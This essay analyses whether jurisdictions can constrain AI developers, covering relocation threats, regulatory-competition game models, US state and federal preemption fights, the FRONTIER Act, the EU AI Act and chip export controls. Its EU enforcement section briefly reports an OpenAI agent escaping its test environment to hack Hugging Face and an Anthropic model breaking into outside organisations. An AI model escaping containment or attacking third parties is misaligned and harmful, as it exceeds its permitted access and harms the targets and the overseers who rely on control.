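Redwood Research expects strong political support for stopping an AI company from leaving the United States, because both parties treat AI leadership as a national security issue. One objection is that the same government has allowed sales of advanced chips to China. Redwood Research answers that chip sales earn money for American companies and can be stopped later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. Its argument seems right for a sudden departure by OpenAI or Anthropic, which would be front-page news.

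Even an uncertain threat of government intervention could be enough to keep a project from leaving. Suppose that foreign sites are as good as American ones, moving is otherwise free, the efficiency gap is 10% and friction is 2%. A safe project at home then yields 0.98 and an unsafe one abroad yields 1.10. If the government intervenes and the company must spend half as much again to replace what it lost, the unsafe project yields only 0.73. On average, leaving stops being worthwhile once the chance of intervention is above about 33%. If intervention would destroy the project, a chance of 11% is enough. With a tenfold efficiency gap, even the threat of destruction would deter the move only if the chance were above 90%.

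Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the closest thing to a real test. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, then invited Anthropic to expand there, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. After the June order, European politicians asked the EU to offer the company a new home, according to *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (Knudsen, 2026). In October its headquarters were still in San Francisco. This fits Redwood Research's prediction, though Anthropic may not have wanted to leave, and it also had its staff, customers and planned share sale to consider.

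These powers also belong to the federal government alone. California can't stop a company from moving to Texas, just as it couldn't stop Uber from moving its cars to Arizona. A state has to rely on its location advantage or write rules that still apply after a company moves. A president who opposed a state's safety rules would have no reason to help enforce them.

### New sites and departing staff

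A company can leave without announcing it by keeping its headquarters and putting more of each new project abroad. By June 2026, American AI companies were taking record amounts of office space in London, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also opened offices in Singapore, and OpenAI is building a data centre in Abu Dhabi with the US government's approval.

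None of these moves looks like an attempt to avoid safety rules, but they could make a later exit cheaper. If half of the company's assets in the example above were already beyond the government's reach, intervention would raise the company's costs by 25% instead of 50%. The chance of intervention would have to be above 54%, not 33%, to deter the company.

Redwood Research expects gradual moves to provoke a backlash too, but the government has a weaker record of responding to them. The Biden administration made a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but the Trump administration dropped it. For now, who owns the computing power matters more than where it is, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a developer that rents from them abroad is still using a supplier that must obey American law.

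Redwood Research concedes that the government probably can't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough for them to compete with the companies they left. Open-weight models weaken this argument, because a new team abroad could start from a model only a few months behind the best. Even that lag would hurt the team far more than a 10% efficiency advantage would help it. The team would also need chips, which the US could refuse to supply. But a well-funded team could catch up over time, especially if many researchers left together.

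American immigration policy might encourage such departures. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that the government could take "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its staff because of the company's views on AI policy. Between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, officials approved H-1B skilled-worker visas for 219 of the company's employees or recruits. A government can therefore keep a company's chips and models while driving away some of the people who know how to build them.

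### Threats to leave California

Redwood Research points out that AI companies have used the threat of relocation to resist regulation. In an August 2024 letter to Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, OpenAI said the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Bloomberg reported that the company had also paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, before any company had to decide whether to leave because of it.

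OpenAI's next dispute with the state was about its corporate structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that executives had discussed leaving California if its attorney general blocked the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI denied planning to leave. When the attorney general accepted a revised plan in October, the company promised to stay. Both sides got something from this bargain, whether or not OpenAI had meant to threaten the state.

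SB 53 became law in the same period and has applied since January 2026. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI mainly complained about overlap with federal and European rules. Both companies are still headquartered in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence that AI companies would tolerate strict rules, because SB 53 requires little that they weren't already doing, and moving to another state wouldn't exempt them from it.

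Other well-known departures from California had different causes. Elon Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, and blamed a state law on gender identity in schools. A month later, he publicly supported SB 1047. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, reportedly cut some of their ties to California around the end of 2025, when campaigners were proposing a one-off 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires living there. A wealth tax gives owners a reason to move themselves but not their companies, and Google's headquarters stayed in Mountain View.

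## What happens when jurisdictions compete for the same AI projects?

Competition for AI projects can weaken safety rules, leave them unchanged or strengthen them. In theory, the outcome depends mainly on how much of the harm from unsafe AI falls on the jurisdiction that allows it, and for the most serious risks that share is small. In practice, several governments loosened existing or planned rules in 2025 and 2026, but lobbying, lawsuits and pressure from the US government explain most of these changes better than competition for projects does.

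### Three theories of regulatory competition

The most hopeful theory comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, whose *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956) describes households choosing among towns with different taxes and services. People who want good schools and will pay for them move to one town, and people who prefer low taxes move to another. Competition then matches local rules to what residents want, and nobody gains by making the towns alike. Tiebout assumed that households can move freely, know what each town offers and have many to choose from, and that no town's services help or harm its neighbours.

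In 1988 Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab extended the idea from households to industry. In their model, towns can attract investment by relaxing limits on pollution. More investment raises local wages, but the same residents breathe the dirtier air, so each town relaxes its limits only as far as its residents want. The result fails if the pollution drifts into the next town, or if the town government relies on taxes on the investment and so wants more of it than residents do.

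In 1974, the legal scholar William Cary described a race to the bottom in American company law. A company can register in any state, regardless of where it does business, and pays fees to that state. Cary argued that Delaware had attracted large companies with rules that favoured managers over shareholders, and that other states had loosened theirs to keep up. Delaware collected the fees, while most of the shareholders lived elsewhere. Critics replied that investors pay less for shares in badly run companies, which gives managers a reason to avoid weak rules. Market pressure of this kind is less likely to correct weak AI rules, because the victim of a cyberattack may never have dealt with the company whose model made the attack possible.

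Strict rules can also spread, as the political scientist David Vogel showed in *Trading Up* (1995). California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers could not afford to give up its market. Once they had designed cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. This works best for rules on products. An exhaust limit covers every new car sold in California, wherever it was built, but a limit on factory smoke covers only factories in the state.

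### An example with two places

Suppose that two equally attractive places, A and B, each host AI projects worth $10 billion to them. If only one of them loosens its safety rules, projects worth $4 billion move there from the other. Each place that loosens its rules also causes expected harm of $6 billion, and half of that harm falls on each place. The table gives the result for A and then for B, in billions of dollars:

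| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A loosens** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each gets $1 billion more by loosening its rules. Both therefore loosen and end up with $4 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each they would have had if neither had loosened.

Now suppose that all the harm stays in the place that causes it:

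| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 10, 10 | 6, 8 |
| **A loosens** | 8, 6 | 4, 4 |

Loosening now costs A $2 billion whatever B does, so both jurisdictions stay strict. The only change is where the harm falls. The projects are just as mobile as before, and unsafe AI is just as harmful.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

In this example, a government loosens its rules if the projects it would attract are worth more to it than the harm it would suffer. If the projects are worth $4 billion and the total harm is $6 billion, it keeps its rules strict only if at least two-thirds of the harm falls within its borders.

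No country would bear close to that share of the harm from the worst AI risks. If harm fell evenly on the world's people, Argentina would bear about 0.6% of it and the United States about 4%. If their governments cared only about their own residents, Argentina would accept up to about $700 billion of worldwide harm to gain $4 billion, and the United States would accept up to about $100 billion. Small countries therefore have the strongest motive to undercut others, though they usually have less to offer developers. The second table is a better fit for more local harms, such as those from unfair hiring software.

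The comparison also depends on how many projects would move. When the condition for staying holds, a rival jurisdiction that loosens its rules attracts no projects unless it also offers subsidies. This removes most of the motive for a race to the bottom.

A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will also loosen its rules, even if all the harm would fall on its own people.

### A game between regulators and companies

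The two-place example leaves out companies, which can break rules, lobby against them or leave a market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or escalate, for example by enforcing its rules more strictly or applying its law to conduct abroad. A company can then leave the market.

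The game can end in four ways within one jurisdiction. There may be no regulation. If there is, companies may comply and adapt their products. Some companies may comply while others evade, which leaves unsafe products on sale and puts compliant firms at a disadvantage. Or companies may leave, as Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws.

Whether a company complies with a government's rules depends on what it expects the government to do later. Suppose a market is worth $100 million to a company, and complying costs $10 million. If the company evades the rules and the government escalates, the company has to comply anyway and loses another $30 million. The company therefore makes $90 million if it complies, $100 million if it evades and the government tolerates it, and $60 million if it evades and the government escalates. It complies only if it puts the chance of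 escalation above 25%. If the market were worth only $5 million, the company would rather leave than comply, which is why small jurisdictions have trouble imposing costly rules on foreign firms.

When many governments play at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results:

- **Separate regimes.** Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
- **Harmonisation.** Governments align their rules through treaties or mutual recognition, often with support from companies that want a single standard.
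- **The "Brussels effect".** Companies follow one large market's strict rules everywhere, as Apple did when it switched its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it.
- **Fragmentation.** Rules differ so much that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off for governments. Companies can exploit differences between countries' rules through regulatory arbitrage, but the world market breaks up if each government closes the loopholes by itself. Groups of like-minded countries might agree on common rules, but Lancieri expects high stakes and differing interests to push countries towards isolation.

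In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues predicted that regulation would fragment, with jurisdictions cooperating on selected topics. They thought the greater danger was that companies would persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules. Since then, state and European rules for advanced models have converged, which partly contradicts the forecast. But CSIS found that they converged on what companies already did. That is close to the danger Lancieri and colleagues described.

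### Separating competition from other pressures

Competition for projects is a plausible cause of a change in the rules only if the change could bring in projects that would otherwise go elsewhere, or keep projects that would otherwise leave. There should also be some sign that officials acted for that reason. The table applies these two tests to recent cases:

| Place | What happened | Direction | Most likely main cause |
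|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | President promised to leave AI unregulated | Loosening, mostly not yet law | Competition for projects, and the president's beliefs |
| European Union | Postponed duties for high-risk AI | Loosening | Late standards and lobbying |
| California, New York and Illinois | Passed laws on advanced models | Tightening | Shared ideas among lawmakers and experts |
| Connecticut | Passed a broad AI law | Tightening | State politics, despite lobbying |
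| Utah | Bill on advanced models failed | No effect | Federal pressure |
| Colorado | Replaced its 2024 AI act | Loosening | Lobbying, lawsuits and concern for local industry |

### Argentina's offer to AI companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has competed for AI projects more openly than any other leader in the table. In June 2026, he and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote in the Financial Times that their government would keep AI "unregulated" and offer AI companies the most attractive legal and tax environment, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). Milei also proposed a new kind of company that AI agents or robots could run without people. Sturzenegger later said that the government would regulate AI only if a problem arose, according to La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina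 “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026).

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that AI-run companies could become experts in legal loopholes and regulatory arbitrage, and that the threat of prison would not deter them. Domestic politics tightened the proposal before it could become law. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's own bloc in the Argentine Senate, said the bloc would amend the bill to require responsible humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

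The best-known project predates Milei's article. On 10 October 2025, two weeks before midterm elections, his office announced Stargate Argentina, a data centre in Patagonia that would draw up to 500 megawatts and cost up to $25 billion. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, a local company. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) describes the letter as an agreement to "explore" a project in which OpenAI might buy computing capacity. Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025) reported that week that OpenAI did not plan to invest any money.

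Sur Energy hoped to start building in 2026 and open the site in early 2027. By May 2026 nobody had submitted the project to RIGI, the government's incentive scheme for large investments, which had approved 17 other projects and was reviewing 23 more, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026). In August Sur Energy's co-founder, Emiliano Kargieman, said there was still no definitive contract with OpenAI. More than a year after the announcement, La Opinión's *La Argentina en la carrera global por los centros de datos* found that construction had not begun on Stargate Argentina or any other large data centre planned for Patagonia.

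Patagonia has gas, wind, cold weather and empty land, but it lacks high-capacity power lines and reliable fibre-optic connections. Jungco's *Tech Firms Plan Billion-Dollar AI Data Centers in Patagonia* (2026) reports that the energy company Pampa Energía, which wants to host a different 500-megawatt data centre, estimates that the electrical infrastructure alone would cost nearly $900 million. Interested companies want to start with pilots of 20 to 40 megawatts. Argentina has 29 data centres, compared with 5,427 in the United States, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* (2026).

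Neighbouring countries have done better. Formosa Deportiva's *Centros de datos a hiperescala*, a Spanish version of a Reuters story, reports that Amazon is going ahead with a very large data centre in Chile and that Google is building one in Uruguay. Chile's government proposed an AI law with EU-style risk categories in 2024, which evidently didn't deter Amazon.

Milei's government is also offering lower taxes. A bill called the Súper RIGI would cap income tax on new technology projects at 15%, compared with 25% under the existing scheme. A company would keep $85 of every $100 of profit instead of $75, or about 13% more. The bill passed the lower house in June and cleared Senate committees on 20 November, according to Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto*, but the full Senate had not yet voted.

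The bill would also protect approved projects for 30 years from changes to tax, currency, economic or environmental law that reduce their profits. Investors have little reason to rely on a promise not to regulate if the next president can reverse it, and some are waiting for the 2027 election. A 30-year guarantee would make the promise more credible, but it could also make it expensive for Argentina to adopt safety rules later, even after an accident.

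Argentina's experience so far suggests that light regulation can't make up for missing infrastructure, though data centres take so long to build that it is early to judge. The case is also weak evidence about developers who want to escape safety rules, because OpenAI would have rented computing power in Patagonia while keeping its headquarters in San Francisco, where California's law would still apply to it. For that project, cheap energy and low taxes probably mattered more than the absence of AI rules.

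### The European Union postpones its high-risk duties

The EU AI Act places some of its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps to run critical infrastructure. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. After the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, the EU moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

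The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards describing how companies could comply were late, and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. In September Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The Trump administration had also spent much of the year attacking European technology laws.

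Competition over where companies locate doesn't explain the delay well. The high-risk duties are conditions for selling in the EU, so a company can't escape them by moving to Texas. The EU also kept its duties for the most advanced general-purpose models and didn't delay the fines for breaking them. A government trying to attract leading AI laboratories would probably have relaxed those duties first.

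Fear of losing products may have mattered more. Meta and Apple delayed or withheld some of their newest AI products in Europe and cited legal uncertainty, according to Lancieri and colleagues. In their game, this is the threat of withdrawal, which a company can make without moving any staff or chips. European officials also worried that local businesses would adopt AI more slowly than American ones. This is competition between economies in a broad sense, but it would exist even if AI projects could not relocate.

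### Which state laws spread?

California has more leading AI developers to lose than any other state, but it was the first to pass a law on the safety of the most advanced models, SB 53. Other states then borrowed from it. California lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, and New York, Illinois and a Massachusetts bill followed, according to CSIS. All three also followed California in adding loss of control over AI to the risks that developers must consider. New York and the Massachusetts bill also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

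Some rules became looser when one jurisdiction copied another. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered certain cheap models that developers had trained on the outputs of more powerful ones, a method called distillation. New York dropped this provision and moved closer to California's text.

Vogel's theory may explain part of the spread, because a company that has written a safety framework for California can reuse it in Illinois with little extra work. CSIS gives more weight to the overlap among the people involved. State lawmakers coordinated their bills, and Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani both co-wrote the report that informed California's law and helped lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

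Competition for projects could explain why the laws are modest. California's legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote, while Illinois, which has no leading developer, kept its audits. But CSIS attributes New York's similar retreat to fierce opposition. Lobbying and competition are hard to separate in California, where companies have threatened to leave over other proposals, because such a threat is a form of lobbying that can work even if the company would never leave.

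Connecticut shows that a state can resist this pressure, though fear of losing business may have delayed its law. Governor Ned Lamont opposed AI bills in 2024 and 2025, partly because he feared they would hold back innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed a broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Lamont to veto it. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

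### Federal pressure in Utah and Colorado

Utah's HB 286 resembled the laws in California and New York. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

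*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Republican Doug Fiefia withdrew the Utah bill he wrote and plans to bring it back. Opposing the White House doesn't seem to have hurt him with Republican voters, because in June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The timing of the withdrawal suggests federal pressure, and nothing in the public dispute suggests that Utah was trying to attract a developer from California.

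Colorado offers stronger, though still mixed, evidence of competition. Its 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly and warned that it might harm the state's technology industry. The legislature later postponed the date it would take effect. In 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court.

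Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, says the law removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Polis's warning in 2024 shows that he was concerned about local industry from the beginning. But he still signed the original act, and the state replaced it only after two years of lobbying and two lawsuits. The act also dealt mainly with discrimination inside Colorado, so the episode is weak evidence of how a state would treat a rule against catastrophic risks.

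### Ending competition between states

Congress could end most competition between states over AI rules through preemption. The effect would depend on whether it set a ceiling, which bars states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them go further. Imagine three states that would choose strictness levels of 2, 5 and 8 if left alone, and a national standard of 5:

| Federal policy | State that prefers 2 | State that prefers 5 | State that prefers 8 |
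|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| National standard as a floor | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| National standard as a ceiling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ban on state rules with no national standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A floor halves the difference between the strictest and loosest states, from 6 points to 3, so a project has less to gain by moving. A ceiling removes the difference entirely, but no state can then compensate if Congress sets the national standard too low. A ban on state rules without a national standard also ends the competition between states, but it leaves them all at the lowest level of regulation.

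On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On 11 December, he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

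The president can sue states and withhold some grants, but can't preempt a state law by executive order. That requires a valid federal law or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that existing federal law preempts state acts such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt them. Even if EPIC is right, the threat of a lawsuit can make a state hesitate, as Colorado's case suggests.

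In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It combined duties for developers of advanced models with a three-year limit on state regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A group of 203 lawmakers from 42 state legislatures opposed the limit. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also opposed the draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption of state law and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

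### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would prevent states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

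In return, the federal duties would be stronger than the state ones. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, and the very largest would also have to let a licensed outside body assess their risks continuously. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, far more than the state laws allow. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying that order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

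The bill would also cover some young companies that are not subject to California's fines. It would classify a developer as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

This version of the bill would set a ceiling in those three areas. By Christiano's argument, a high ceiling would be better than a collection of weak state laws, because a project couldn't escape it by moving to another state. But Congress might take years to raise it if AI became more dangerous. Fiefia made a similar objection to the three-year limit in the June draft, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

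On 19 November Trahan published a plan to turn the federal ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a floor more likely, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

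CCIA wants a single set of rules because companies otherwise have to follow different and sometimes conflicting state laws. Its president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. A floor would leave some of this regulatory friction in place. The group's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, not what companies spend on complying with state laws.

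Alan Butler, head of EPIC, argues that Congress could reduce the conflict by matching the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. Neither he nor Schruers expects a comprehensive law soon. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

Neither a floor nor a ceiling would stop other countries from competing for American projects. But a national standard would have one advantage over an equally strict Californian one, because only the federal government could back its standard with export controls.

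## Can a jurisdiction constrain AI built outside its borders?

A government can constrain foreign AI developers by setting conditions on what they sell in its market, or by controlling the chips and other inputs that its companies sell them. The EU mainly does the first and the United States the second. Developers can't escape either kind of rule by moving. But a company that can't sell a model in Europe can still build and use it, and American chip controls make AI more expensive for Chinese companies no matter how safely they build it.

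### The Brussels effect

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". For example, after the EU passed its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, companies changed some of their products outside Europe too, and other governments copied parts of the law.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the EU AI Act when it was still a proposal. They adapted Bradford's conditions into five that make companies more likely to follow EU rules everywhere:

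- The EU market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations.
- Customers keep buying the product even if the rules make it more expensive or less useful.
- Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

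They expected the strongest effect for "high-risk" products such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The EU has since postponed those duties, so this forecast is untested. They also thought legislators might add duties for general-purpose models, which legislators later did. They considered EU-style rules more likely to appear in the laws of US states such as California than in federal law.

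### Comply, split or withdraw?

Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in the EU and $4 billion elsewhere. A new EU rule requires safeguards that cost $100 million a year to design and document, and that also reduce profit by some percentage wherever the company uses them. Selling a second version without the safeguards outside the EU would cost another $150 million a year. The table shows the company's total profit in billions of dollars:

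| Situation | Comply everywhere | Sell two versions | Leave the EU | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards take 2% of profit | 4.80 | 4.73 | 4.00 | Comply everywhere |
| Safeguards take 10% | 4.40 | 4.65 | 4.00 | Sell two versions |
| Safeguards take 80% | 0.90 | 3.95 | 4.00 | Leave the EU |
| Safeguards take 10%, but EU profit is only $0.2 billion | 3.68 | 3.93 | 4.00 | Leave the EU |

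The company complies everywhere if the safeguards take less than 3.75% of its profit. Above that, it sells safe AI in Europe and unsafe AI elsewhere. It gives up a $1 billion market only if the safeguards would take more than 75% of its profit there. A large market can therefore impose expensive rules on what companies sell within it, but companies will follow those rules worldwide only if complying is cheap.

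The result changes if a second version is expensive. A company can switch off a content filter for customers outside the EU at almost no cost, but it can't easily undo a choice it made during training. To sell two versions that were trained differently, it has to develop them separately from an early stage, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". If a rule covered training, and a second model cost $1 billion a year instead of $150 million, the company in the second row would earn $4.4 billion by complying everywhere and $3.8 billion by selling two versions. It would comply everywhere until the safeguards took 18% of its profit, and then leave the EU. Rules on training are therefore more likely to spread beyond the EU than rules on the finished product.

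### What the EU requires of foreign developers

Every company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, foreign or European, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there to deal with the regulator, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, expanding oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

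Some of these duties affect training. For example, if a company's copyright policy rules out certain data, the company would have to train a second model to use that data for customers outside Europe. Other duties, such as giving documents to European authorities, are easier to confine to Europe.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information late that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A misleading answer can lead to a fine, and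 the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions. Mätzler found the AI Office "very cooperative" before it gained these powers.

Two incidents soon raised the question of how far EU law reaches. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily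 gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The act exempts research and testing, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On this reading, the EU can act against a laboratory in California only after its model has escaped and affected Europe.

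The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accepted this broader argument, a market-access rule would apply to some of what foreign developers do before they sell anything. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information.

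Enforcement also depends on what the AI Office can check from Brussels. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that few of the office's staff worked on AI safety before it gained its new powers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to develop ways to verify these, including declarations of how much compute a company used. A European inspector can demand records from a data centre in Texas but can't easily tell whether they are complete.

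### Do companies withhold models from Europe?

Some developers delay or withhold AI models in the EU and the UK, though less often than they used to. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

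The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. These judgements are uncertain because a company may blame a regulator rather than admit that its product isn't ready.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text products. How a government enforces a law can matter as much as the law's content. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but the EU enforced its own more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models.

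The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but developers there could build applications with it from the start. Meta accounted for many of the cases, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either place.

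The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but this is a weak test because the act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The figures do suggest that large companies rarely give up a market the size of Europe when a rule causes them trouble.

### What a sales ban can't stop

Keeping a model off the European market doesn't prevent a company from training it, selling it elsewhere or using it to help develop the next one. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so a sales ban would not have prevented the attack. A sales ban also wouldn't protect Europeans from a criminal abroad who uses a banned model against them.

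A ban affects development mainly by making it less profitable. Leaving the EU costs the company in the example a fifth of its profit, which might make investors less willing to fund an unsafe model. But a company that expects its next model to be worth far more may carry on without European customers. A ban has even less effect on a developer that gives its weights away, or that works for a government and has no customers to lose.

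### American controls on chips

Chip controls affect developers before they can train a model. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan that depend on American machines and software. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States.

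US export controls still apply to chips after the first sale. A Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips legally may need a licence to resell them to China. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations that generally can't receive goods covered by the export rules without a licence.

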